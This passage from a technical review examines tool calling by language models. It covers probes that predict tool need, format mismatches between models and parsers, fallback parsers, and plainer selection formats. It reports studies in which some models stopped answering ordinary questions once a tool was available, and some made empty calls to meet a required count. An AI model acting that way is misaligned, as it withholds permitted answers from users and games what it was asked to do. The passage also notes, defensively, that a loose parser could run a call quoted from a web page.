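2. The probe converts them into a probability p that the task needs a tool, and the harness compares p with a threshold chosen by the developer.
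3. The harness writes the opening of the reply. If p is below the threshold, the opening is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it is "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there.

Raising the threshold makes the model answer more tasks directly, which saves calls but may skip some that are needed. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task, but the developer must run the model on software that exposes its hidden states, which commercial services generally do not.

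The version with an opening sentence is called soft because the model can still contradict that sentence. In the hard version, the harness writes the first characters of a formatted answer or a tool call, which leaves the model little choice. The table gives results for the soft version with a threshold of 0.5 on the 2,250 one-step tasks.

| Model | Accuracy, default (%) | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill (%) | Calls, default | Calls, Probe&Prefill |
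|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2 | 88.3 | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 | 88.5 | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 69.7 | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 | 92.4 | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1 | 90.1 | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 88.3 | 4,377 | 2,871 |

On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Asking the models to use tools sparingly reduced calls by about as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Individual models varied widely around the 1.7-point average loss. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The other five models, excluding Llama-3.3-70B, lost about 3 points on average.

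The gain for Llama-3.3-70B probably has little to do with the probe. Its accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every threshold, even though the recommendations ranged from using a tool for most tasks to answering most directly. The number of calls hardly changed either. The gain seems to have come from having an opening sentence, whatever its content. The hard version did control the model, but at a threshold of 0.5 its accuracy fell to 56.0%. The hard version worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, where a threshold of 0.3 reduced calls by 20% and accuracy by 1.6 points.

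All these settings are meant to remove unnecessary calls. A developer worried about skipped calls would choose a low threshold, and there is a little evidence that this helps. With a threshold of 0.1, Qwen3-4B made about 5% more calls than by default, and its accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.1%.

Cheng and colleagues tested a more forceful method. When their probe indicated that a tool was needed, they forced the model to produce the token that starts a tool call, and otherwise they blocked that token. On new arithmetic questions, the share of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On general-knowledge questions it fell less, from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama. A decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' definition of need, so these figures don't measure how many more answers were correct.

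Sun and colleagues also compared their method with fine-tuning, which changes the model's own parameters, on the same 900 tasks. The training example was the model's direct answer for tasks it could solve alone, and a full run with tool calls for the rest. Accuracy rose by two to three points in all three small models, but the number of calls fell only for Qwen3-1.7B, by 18%, and rose slightly for the other two. When Qwen3-4B was trained on 6,000 examples, it made 0.998 calls per task, compared with 0.941 before any training. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, left the rate at 0.937. The models had learned to give better answers without becoming more selective about tools. The researchers note that a different training objective might do better.

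On real search questions, a simple instruction saved about as many searches as Probe&Prefill. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two sources, Probe&Prefill halved the number of searches by Qwen3-4B and raised its accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory reduced its searches by 54%, with no change in accuracy. The test had 250 questions, so the model answered seven more correctly with the probe than with the instruction.

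### How one model can call too often and too rarely

Models can overuse tools by default and still skip calls they need, and models in ToolFailBench skipped about 19% of needed calls. The two findings are compatible partly because Sun and colleagues report the total number of calls, which can hide skipped ones. A model that makes two calls on one task and none on the next averages one call per task, but it may have wasted one call and skipped another.

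Cheng and colleagues published counts that separate the two errors. The table converts these counts into rates, showing how often the model made no call when a question needed a tool, and how often it made one when the question didn't.

| Model | Arithmetic: skipped when needed | Arithmetic: called when not needed | General knowledge: skipped when needed | General knowledge: called when not needed |
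|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 31% | 74% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% | 68% | 18% |

Every model sometimes called tools it didn't need and sometimes failed to call tools it did need, on both arithmetic and factual questions. Qwen3-8B used a calculator for nearly half the sums it could do reliably without one, but failed to search for most of the facts it could not recall reliably. It therefore has no general tendency to call tools too often or too rarely, and a single instruction to use tools more or less would not fix both errors.

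These skip rates are much higher than those in ToolFailBench, mainly because the two studies define the need for a tool differently. Cheng and colleagues count a question as needing a tool even if the model answers it correctly nine times out of ten, so skipping many of these calls would have done no harm. In ToolFailBench, a correct answer depends on data that only the tool can supply.

Task length also matters. Llama-3.1-8B made 3,708 calls on the 2,250 one-step tasks in When2Tool, but only 1,005 on the 450 three-step tasks, where full use of the tools would take at least 1,350. It scored 40.2% on those three-step tasks. With Probe&Prefill at a threshold of 0.1, it made 1,361 calls and scored 60.1%.

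Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the probe, which correctly identified that the tasks needed tools, but much of it seems to come from giving the model any opening sentence, as with the larger Llama. At a threshold of 0.9, which favours direct answers, the model made 1,047 calls, hardly more than by default, and still scored 54.3%.

### When an available tool stops a model from answering

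Other models besides Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also stopped answering ordinary questions once they had a tool. Across the six models that Paturi and colleagues tested, the share of correct answers to questions that did not need the tool fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 65.6%, while GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast barely changed, so a more capable model is not necessarily less prone to this failure. The drop was among the largest for integration, where the tool computed definite integrals and the questions asked for indefinite ones.

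The researchers suggest that some models treat the tool as a limit on what they may answer. Using the tool earlier in the conversation did not reliably correct this. Of the 1,056 answers lost when the tool became available, 410 came back after an earlier use, but 232 other answers were lost.

In these failures, the models gave no correct answer to questions that needed no tool, rather than skipping a call they needed to make, and none of the six models is known to be small. The failures are relevant here because they show that a model's reply depends on how it interprets the tool list as well as on how hard the question is. They also suggest a simple remedy. Paturi and colleagues added a short prompt instruction explaining that tools are optional, that they do not restrict what the model may answer, and that it should use one only when the question requires it. Correct answers on the questions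 that needed no tool rose from 38.0% to 83.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 23.4% to 64.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The same instruction made some models skip necessary calls. On questions that needed the tool, GPT-OSS 20B's call rate fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Llama 3.3 70B still called the tool on nearly all of these questions, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%. Because the effect varies by model, a developer who adds such an instruction should test it with the model they will deploy, both on questions that need the tool and on questions that don't.

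## Why do tool calls come out in the wrong format?

When the software can't read a model's tool call, the cause may be the model, the chat template, the serving software that runs the model and usually parses its output, or the rest of the harness. Small models often break the format, especially when an argument is long. But if the harness can't read any of a model's calls, the template or parser may not suit the model, and a larger model may do no better.

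The table shows six kinds of mismatch, using the earlier request for tomorrow's forecast in Tokyo.

| Mismatch | Example | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Broken JSON | `{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Tokyo", "date": "2026-12-06"}` (last brace missing) | The model, or a reply limit that cut the text short |
| Commentary around valid JSON | `I will make a function call: {"name": "get_forecast", ...}` | The model, or a parser that can't separate reasoning from calls |
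| Wrong field names or types | `{"Name": "get_forecast", "Parameter": {...}}` | The model, or a parser built for other field names |
| Call written as ordinary text | `I'll run get_forecast for Tokyo.` | The model, or a template that left out the tools |
| Another family's markup | `[get_forecast(city='Tokyo', date='2026-12-06')]`, sent to a parser for JSON | The operator's choice of template or parser |
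| Text past the stopping point | A correct call, then `Observation: 14 degrees and sunny` | The model, or a harness with the wrong stop setting |

### Broken JSON and extra text

JSON breaks easily when an argument contains code. Inside a JSON string, every double quotation mark needs a backslash before it and every line break must be written as `\n`, so one mistake in a long program makes the whole call unreadable. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) gave models 100 programming problems and one optional tool, `run_tests`, whose only argument is the complete program. Their parser looks for JSON between a pair of tags. The table sorts the first replies from five sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

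| Parameters | Readable call | No tags | Broken JSON | Valid JSON, then extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1 | 93 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 billion | 11 | 22 | 41 | 26 |
| 7 billion | 63 | 3 | 33 | 1 |
| 14 billion | 77 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| 32 billion | 88 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

In some of the replies with no tags, the model solved the problem without trying to call the tool. The parser could read 11 of the 78 replies with tags at 3 billion parameters, 63 of 97 at 7 billion and 88 of 99 at 32 billion.

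Very small models have trouble even with short arguments. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, tested five models with about 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on simple tools such as a calculator and a weather lookup. Each prompt named the tool, supplied every value and asked for a JSON object and nothing else. Only 5 of 1,000 replies complied. After the researchers removed formatting marks and any text before the first opening brace or after the last closing one, 312 replies were readable JSON, and 268 of those were correct calls. The models therefore failed much more often at producing readable JSON than at copying the right tool and values into it. Most of the five are base models, which lack later training in following instructions, so small models with that training should do better.

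The extra text is often only a code fence, the pair of marks around code in a formatted document. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of adding a small model to a phone app, reports that most of the model's early replies were valid JSON inside a code fence. It attributes this to training data, where code usually appears in fences. A fallback parser can remove the fences.

Larger models also produce invalid JSON. Roig (2025) examined 900 agent runs by hand in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* In one run, Granite 4 Small, which has 32 billion parameters, left the last brace off a call to create a directory and did not fix it in 19 more attempts.

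Software can also damage a call that the model wrote correctly. In the phone app, a replacement symbol sometimes appeared in the middle of a word and made the JSON unreadable. The developers suspect that the decoder, which turns tokens back into text, had split a character between two tokens.

Models that reason before they answer need one parser to separate the reasoning from the reply and another to find the tool call, according to *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is* (Wilson, 2026), a guide from the voice-agent company LiveKit. If either parser is missing, the harness may receive no call at all. Red Hat, a software company, warns that a parser may also take arguments from the reasoning instead of the call, so the tool runs with values that appeared only in the reasoning.

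### Wrong field names and types

A parser finds the tool's name and arguments by their labels. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Name" and "Parameter" where the format requires "name" and "arguments". The model in the phone app sometimes translated labels, writing the Portuguese "dicas" instead of "hints". The developers think the model applied an instruction about the output language to the labels as well as the content.

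The parser is at fault if it can't handle the labels the model normally uses. Some model families write "parameters" where others write "arguments". Red Hat warns that a parser built for one label may accept a call that uses the other but pass on an empty set of values. The tool then runs with the wrong input, and the log shows no obvious error.

Similar mistakes occur in the arguments. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025) distinguishes missing parameters, invented parameter names and values of the wrong type, such as the number 6 in a field that needs a date written as text. It also notes that business software often has unintuitive parameter names, in which case the tool's designer is partly responsible for the mistakes.

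A small model may find it harder than a large one to recover from a wrong parameter name. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an error lowered task completion by 15.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so these figures do not measure how often either model writes a wrong name. They cut off successful agent runs partway, and these runs could have come from a different model. They then added a call with a similar but incorrect name for one parameter, along with the call's result, and had each model continue from there.

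The researchers also tested wrong values. The table gives the drop in task completion, in percentage points, after each kind of error.

| Model | Wrong parameter name | Wrong parameter value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| InternLM2.5, 7B | 17.0 | 23.3 |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 12.0 | 20.3 |

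In all three families, the larger model recovered better from a wrong name. Size helped less with wrong values, and in the Qwen family it made almost no difference. This may be because a wrong name often triggers an error message, while a wrong value can return a result that looks normal.

### Ordinary text and the wrong markup

Sometimes a model writes something useful for the task but doesn't put it in a tool call. In one run that Roig examined, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, wrote Python code but did not pass it to the tool that runs Python. The model was probably at fault, since it used the same tools correctly in many other runs.

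In other cases the template is to blame. Wang and Sang found that DeepSeek-Coder's chat template never puts the tool descriptions into the prompt.

Qwen2.5-Coder's tool calls went undetected because its output format didn't match the parser's. For the Qwen2.5 family, vLLM's manual recommends a parser that looks for JSON between tags, but the Coder models tend to put the JSON in a code fence instead. Wang and Sang ran the 7-billion-parameter version on 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. The parser found no calls, although 166 replies contained JSON that named an available tool and gave arguments for it.

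A volunteer had written a template and parser for these models. Installing either one alone recovered no calls, but with both installed, the server read a call in 196 of the 200 tasks. The new parser looks for a different pair of tags, which the model writes only when prompted with the new template. On the leaderboard's simple single-call tasks, the official score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 with no change to the model.

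With the original parser, the larger Coder models lost more calls than the smaller ones. On the 100 programming problems, the parser missed 0 replies that looked like calls at 1.5 billion parameters, 4 at 3 billion, 21 at 7 billion, 36 at 14 billion and 80 at 32 billion. A program counted these replies, and about one in ten of those that people checked was a false alarm. The server recorded zero calls at every size, so a developer who switched to a larger model would have seen no improvement, even though the larger model attempted many more calls.

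The parser was working as designed. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 saved replies and found no call that it should have accepted but missed. Other parsers do have bugs. Laguna's developers found that existing open-source parsers could produce invalid calls when the server sent the reply in pieces of more than one token, and they contributed improved parsers to vLLM (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026).

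### Text that runs past the call

Some harnesses use ordinary words to mark the stages of a task. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an agent that works this way, built for engineers who investigate faulty chips. The model writes a thought, an action and the action's input. When it writes the word "Observation", the harness should stop the model, run the tool and insert the result.

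This worked with Mixtral, but the Llama 3 models did not stop at the keyword, which broke the loop. The team suspects this happened because the models split text into tokens differently. For example, a stop rule that looks for one token will miss the same word if a model builds it from other tokens. The team added a version of the prompt with the keyword "Response" and made the harness choose the stop word for each model. They used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and describe the problem for the whole family, so small model size doesn't seem to explain it.

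Roig found a similar failure in Llama 4 Maverick. After finishing a call, the model wrote "Let's wait for the tool result", made up an error message and then repeated fragments of it. As in Gurram's tests, stopping the model at the end of the call would have prevented this.

### Telling the causes apart in the raw output

*IntentKV* (Li, Lou and Li, 2026) reports several kinds of failure from tests of a way to reduce the memory that agents need in long conversations. In a small trial on difficult research questions that required searching about 100,000 documents, three Qwen models averaged 3.3 tool calls per question. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters), Mistral-Small-3.2 (24 billion), GLM-4-9B and a converted copy of gpt-oss-20b all averaged zero.

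Their raw output shows different causes:

- Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo wrote fluent answers and attempted no call. The answer to one question was a hat-shop brand from Florence, but Mistral-Nemo named a "Dr. Jane Smith".
- GLM-4-9B wrote structured calls in its own format. The installed parser was for later GLM models and could not read them. The researchers estimate that adapting it would take 100 to 150 lines of code, plus changes to the template.
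- The copy of gpt-oss-20b produced short refusals that turned into repeated symbols. The researchers blame a loss of numerical precision when someone converted the model's parameters to another format.

Mistral-Small needed further tests because the server had an identifier problem like vLLM's, which stopped every conversation on its second turn. After Li and colleagues fixed this, the model still made no calls on the research questions. It was able to use the format, since it wrote a correct call when they asked a short question about a software release date. On three of the research questions, it made no calls even when the prompt required it to search before answering.

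The researchers conclude that these models lack training in long searches. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and three questions is a very small sample. In ToolFailBench, Llama-3.1-8B called tools for nearly every question that didn't need one, so its result here may apply only to long research questions in this setup.

### How to find the fault

A developer can check the possible causes in the following order.

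1. **Inspect the raw text.** Send the server a simple request, such as a question about the weather in Tokyo with one weather tool attached, and save the model's output before any parser changes it. Wilson recommends a test like this because it leaves out the rest of the agent. If the call arrives in the reply's structured field for tool calls, the serving software can handle at least a simple call, and the harness is the next place to look. If the call appears as ordinary text, the model has seen the tool and the parser is the main suspect. If there is no text at all, check the limit on reply length. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which classifies errors from raw output, found that empty replies were common in small Qwen2.5 models with long system prompts.

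2. **Check the template.** Print the complete prompt that the template produces. It should contain the tool's name, description and arguments, and any sample calls should use tools that exist. The ready-made template for Qwen2.5-Coder included sample calls to a weather tool that Wang and Sang's harness did not offer, so they rewrote them.

3. **Check the parser.** Run the saved text through the parser on its own. If it finds no call, compare the tags and field names in the text with the ones it accepts. If it finds a call that the live server missed, suspect a problem with text sent in pieces, like the one in the Laguna report. Then return a tool result and let the model take a second turn, which would reveal a fault like the one with Mistral's identifiers.

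4. **Test the model.** Repeat the simple request with tool calls set to "required", as Wang and Sang's published test script does. A valid call shows that the server can return one. It doesn't show that the model can write the format unaided, because vLLM blocks invalid tokens in this mode. Next, return the setting to "auto" and try both short and realistic tasks, counting missing calls separately from unreadable ones. If the template and parser have passed their checks, the remaining errors probably come from the model.

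The prompt is best left alone until these checks are complete, because stronger instructions can make the results worse. When Wang and Sang made tool use mandatory for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B without fixing the mismatch, the parser still found no calls. Unreadable outputs rose from about 0 to 46 in 100, and problems solved fell from 31 to 15. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a prompt requiring at least 50 tool calls encouraged Claude models to use tools, but Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the target.

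## Can a custom parser or a plainer format recover lost calls?

A custom parser can recover a tool call that a model has written in the wrong format. In one test, a simple parser raised the share of usable calls from about zero to 70–80% for two very small Qwen models at their best settings. But a parser can't help a model that never writes a call, and a parser that accepts too much may run text that was only an example. A plainer format, in which the model marks each tool YES or NO, also improved accuracy in a 2025 experiment. However, none of the models in that experiment was known to be small, and none of the tools took arguments.

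### How a fallback parser works

A fallback parser is extra code for replies in which the normal parser finds no call. A cautious version has five steps:

1. Run the normal parser for the model's native call format. If it finds a call, go straight to step 4.
2. Search the raw text for anything else that could be a call, such as JSON in a code fence or another model family's markup.
3. Convert each candidate to one standard form, with a tool name and a set of arguments.
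4. Check the name against the tools offered in this request, and the arguments against the tool's schema.
5. Run a recovered call only if it is the single candidate and it passes. Otherwise run nothing and record why.

Suppose the harness expects JSON between tags, and the model answers the question about Tokyo with "I'll check the forecast", followed by a code fence that contains this line:

`{"name": "get_forecast", "parameters": {"city": "Tokyo", "date": "2026-12-06"}}`

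The normal parser finds no tags and returns nothing. The fallback parser discards the sentence and the fence, leaving one JSON object. It renames "parameters" to "arguments", the label the harness requires. It then confirms that `get_forecast` is on the list, that both required arguments are present and that the date has the right format. The harness can now run the call.

If the model writes "tomorrow" in the date field, the parser should refuse the call. It could work out a date, but if a user in California wants a forecast for Tokyo, tomorrow may be a different date in each place. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends repairing a malformed call only when it has exactly one possible reading. This rule comes from a catalogue based mainly on building one desktop agent, and Joshi tested it only on that agent.

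A parser can usually add a missing final brace safely, but it can't safely repair a call containing an email that stops mid-sentence. It could add the closing quotation mark and braces to make valid JSON, but the harness would then send an unfinished email. Joshi lists running incomplete calls after a cut-off reply among the known faults of agent software.

Some repairs carry little risk. In an experiment in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), models copied the label "you:" from a sample dialogue in the prompt into their replies, and the parser rejected those replies. Models did this more often in some of the harnesses being compared than in others, so the researchers had to discard a full run. They removed the labels from the sample and made the parser strip any label at the start of a reply.

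*A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) describes schema-aligned parsing, which goes further by using the schema to correct errors in the model's output. For instance, if the schema requires a number in a field, such a parser could convert the text "6" into the number 6, but it couldn't use the schema to work out which number the model meant by "a few".

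### Text that was never meant as a call

Validation shows that a call is possible, not that the model meant to make it. If a user asks a coding agent how its delete tool works, a helpful answer might include this example:

`{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}}`

The tool exists and the argument is valid, so the call passes every check in step 4. A fallback parser that runs any valid JSON would delete the file. It could also run a call that the model quoted from a web page, which would let the page's author run tools on the user's computer.

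*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used a parser with a related flaw. The study limited Qwen3-4B to 200 tokens per reply, and 352 of its 500 replies stopped while the model was still reasoning. The parser searched the unfinished reasoning and returned the first tool on its list that appeared there. All 61 errors recorded for the model came from these replies. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 377 calls were complete and three errors remained. This parser only scored answers, but in a live harness the same rule could have run tools that the model had only mentioned in its reasoning.

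Several restrictions reduce the danger. The parser can ignore reasoning, refuse any reply that reached the length limit, and accept JSON only when the reply contains little else. The harness can automatically run recovered calls to tools that only read information, and ask the user before running one that sends, deletes or buys something. Each restriction will lose some genuine calls. For example, a parser that refuses replies with several possible calls will also reject a correct request for the weather in two cities.

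### A small test with seven local models

kuroko, in *What Happens When Local LLMs Fail at Tool Calling*, reports a small practical test from 2026. The developer gave seven models a file called `hello.py` and asked them to add a farewell function, which takes one call to read the file and another to edit it. The models had 7 to 24 billion parameters and ran on the developer's own coding agent, Whet.

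Four models passed: Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, GLM-4.7-Flash (listed at 19 billion) and Devstral Small 2 (24 billion). The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 passed only after kuroko changed a prompt instruction about retrying failed calls. All three Qwen2.5 models failed, in different ways:

- The 14-billion-parameter Coder model wrote a correct `read_file` call as JSON in a code block, so Whet ran nothing.
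- The 7-billion-parameter model read the file, then asked the user whether to edit it.
- The standard 14-billion-parameter model tried to replace text that didn't match the file, then gave up.

kuroko added a fallback parser for the first problem. It successfully extracted `read_file` calls from the Coder model's text, but reading the file was only the first half of the task. For the second problem, kuroko added code that detects a question and tells the model to use its tools instead. This code acted in three of five runs, though kuroko doesn't report how many of them then succeeded. The developer's own verdict is that both changes "helped partially".

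The test had one task and one initial run per model, so it can't establish success rates. It does show that a parser can't fix every failure. The only small model that failed had used the correct format for its one call, and no parser could have found the missing edit.

Software on the tool's side also can't recover a call that the model never makes. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) tested fallbacks that let a tool work even if the model left out a job number. On ten download requests, Qwen3-32B called the tool every time, so the fallbacks could take effect. A Mistral model asked the user for the number every time and never called the tool.

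### How many calls a parser recovers

Shahriar and Mastoi provide a stronger measurement. Almost none of their five models' output was readable as JSON until a forgiving parser removed the surrounding text. The table shows how many correct calls this parser recovered from 100 prompts, both when the models always chose the most probable token and when they chose tokens partly at random.

| Model | Parameters | Most probable token | Partly random |
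|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 72 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 75 | 79 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0 | 7 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0 | 3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.4 billion | 0 | 0 |

The forgiving parser made both Qwen models usable for simple calls but barely helped the other three, whose replies included Python code and unfinished text. Random sampling also cut the smaller Qwen model's correct calls by more than half, so one setting can undo much of a parser's benefit.

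The parser still missed some predictable cases. When the larger Qwen model always chose the most probable token, it succeeded on every calculation, email and to-do prompt but failed all 20 weather prompts because of formatting. The parser also fails if a reply contains two JSON objects, because it keeps everything from the first brace to the last, and the combined text is not valid JSON. Reading each object separately would avoid this, but the parser would then need a rule for choosing between them.

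Every prompt in this test required a tool call, so the results don't measure how often the forgiving parser would run a call by mistake. Measuring that would also require replies in which a call appears only as an example, a quotation or an abandoned plan.

The best evidence for a larger model is Wang and Sang's test of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. A matching template and parser recovered 196 of 200 calls, while a fallback parser alone could have recovered at most 166. It therefore seems better to fix the template first and keep the fallback parser for any calls that are still lost.

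A custom parser may recover few calls from a newer model that uses its own format. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B produced parseable calls in 98% to nearly 100% of attempts on three collections of prompts. But 10%, 37% and 50% of the calls the researchers kept from these collections were invalid, for example because of wrong arguments. A parser can reject some of these calls but can't supply the right values. In a test of *Mingbird* (2026), a harness for small models, the call-repair code never ran, so the test could not measure its effect.

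Gains credited to a parser can also come from other parts of the harness. *Forge* (Zambelli, 2026) presents free software for making tool calls more reliable. It can run between an existing agent and the model's server, where it finds calls in code fences and in the Mistral and Qwen markup and rewrites them in the form the agent expects. According to the software's manual, this gives the "biggest practical lift" to Mistral-family models. The manual also reports that the software takes an 8-billion-parameter model from single digits to 84% on 26 test scenarios, but that gain includes the effects of retries and other safeguards as well as the parser.

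Recovering a call may help a small model more than a large one. In *MENTOR* (2025), 31.6% of a small model's calls were invalid, compared with 1.7% for its teacher, a large model. The small model's accuracy was 73.2% normally and 43.4% when it made an invalid call, while the teacher's fell by only 0.5 points. Hard problems may explain some of the small model's drop by causing both invalid calls and wrong answers, so repairing the calls would probably not recover all of the lost accuracy.

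### Natural Language Tools

A developer can ask the model for a format that is easier to write than JSON, instead of repairing its JSON. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) proposes a system with three steps. First, a model reads the user's message and a list of tools, writes a short explanation, and marks every tool YES or NO. A simple parser then finds the tools marked YES, and the harness runs them. Finally, the same model or another one writes the answer from the results.

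For a music venue's customer service, the first model's list might include these lines:

```text
Past Purchases -- YES
Available discounts -- NO
Talk to a Human -- NO
Assessment finished.
```

This format makes some failures easier to detect. A missing line means that the model didn't consider a tool, and a missing last line suggests that the reply was cut off. An ordinary reply with no call doesn't show whether either failure occurred.

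The researchers tested ten models on two invented services, a music venue with seven tools and a mental health service with eight. Each service had 16 messages. Of the 32, six needed no tool, 12 needed one and 14 needed several. Every model saw each message five times in each format with each of two prompt versions, for 640 trials per model and 6,400 in all. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

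| Model | Correct with structured calls (%) | Correct with YES/NO list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 92.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.4 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.2 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.6 | 82.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 77.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 39.7 | 90.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.4 | 71.9 |
| **Average** | **69.1** | **87.5** |

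Every model improved, by 18.4 percentage points on average. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout account for much of the gain, and the other eight models gained about 12.5 points. The improvement persisted when GPT-5 nano rewrote the prompts and tool descriptions, but fell from 21.2 points to 15.4.

Johnson and colleagues also report that variance fell by 70%, from 0.0411 to 0.0121, and conclude that the format makes tool calls more consistent. Their per-model results give the same figures when the variance is calculated across 40 average scores, one for each combination of model, service and prompt version. The variance therefore measures how much accuracy differed between models and settings, rather than whether a model makes the same choice each time it sees the same message. Much of the fall comes from the scores of Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout moving closer to those of the other models.

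None of the tools took arguments, so the experiment tested only the choice of tools. A model could ask for past purchases, for example, without giving an order number. In the Tokyo example, the harness could not work out which city or date to use from a YES beside a forecast tool. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture* suggests choosing the tool in one step and filling in its arguments in another, and cites research in which such a split helped smaller models. The second step would still need a format for the arguments, so its output could also be unreadable.

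The results may not carry over to small models either. GPT-5 nano's size is undisclosed, and the open models all have far more than 10 billion parameters. The smallest model of known size, GPT-OSS 20B, scored 83% with the YES/NO list, but the researchers did not test it with structured calls.

### Did plain language cause the improvement?

In both versions, the model received one message, explained its reasoning and chose tools, but didn't write an answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether a separate answering step helps, and the 18.4-point gain must come from differences in how the model chose tools.

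Plain language was only one of these differences. In the YES/NO version, the model also had to decide on every tool, while in the structured version it had to name only the relevant ones. This difference could matter most for messages that need several tools, and Johnson and colleagues found that structured calls failed more often on such messages. A fairer test of plain language would add a version in which the model marks every tool true or false in JSON.

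The two prompts also differed in their instructions. Under the YES/NO prompt, the model had to say whether a topic had come up or was relevant, but under the structured prompt it was supposed to call functions only for topics "clearly mentioned". In one example, a customer complains that lawn seating is expensive and wishes it cost less. The expected answer is the discounts tool, which is relevant even though the customer never mentions discounts. A model that followed the structured prompt closely could skip that tool and be marked wrong.

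The rewritten, structured prompt for the music venue also contains an error. The entry for the tool that recalls a previous conversation describes the website instead. This can't explain the overall result, since the gain was larger with the original prompts, but it makes one of the comparisons less fair.

The YES/NO version used 31% fewer tokens, 905 per trial instead of 1,319. It needed less input because the structured version sent the tool descriptions both in the prompt and as formal definitions, but it produced 38% more output because the model had to list every tool. The total also leaves out the later answering step, which an agent built this way needs even for a message that requires no tool. An ordinary model could answer such a message at once.

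### Converting free text with a second model

Two-stage parsing also lets the model write freely, but uses a second model call to turn the text into data. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses it in software that simulates groups of people, such as stock traders. The first model decides what its character will do and writes the decision in plain text. The harness sends this text and a schema to a second model, GPT-4.1 mini by default, and asks it to extract the necessary information as JSON, keeping the original wording where possible. Ordinary code then checks the JSON against the schema.

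Kuroki and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that strict output formats can weaken a model's reasoning. Their sample code uses two-stage parsing to produce the character's final decision, but sends tool requests through the usual tool interface. Their work therefore shows how to recover structured data from free text, but does not measure whether this approach recovers lost tool calls.

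The main drawback is that every reply needs a second request, even when the reply is already valid JSON. A simulation of 100 people over 240 months, with one decision per person per month, would need 48,000 requests instead of 24,000. The second model can be cheaper, but it can't start until the first has finished.

The second model may also change the meaning. In the sample code, it receives only the first model's text and the schema, not the original task. If a trader writes "I could buy 100 shares, but I'll wait", the second model might extract an order for 100 shares, and the order would pass the schema check. If the text omits a required value, the second model may invent one, because its output must fit the schema. A developer can catch some of these errors by checking that every extracted name and number appears in the first model's text, but this would miss the mistaken order for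 100 shares.

Extraction can be hard even for capable models. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) tested two models on turning users' questions into JSON with a generic schema that didn't name the specific fields. Qwen2.5-3B's output was exactly right 58% of the time, and GPT-4o mini's 38%. In a separate test, a system using GPT-4o mini with named fields and declared types made the right tool call 98% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, but they suggest that GPT-4o mini needs a detailed schema.

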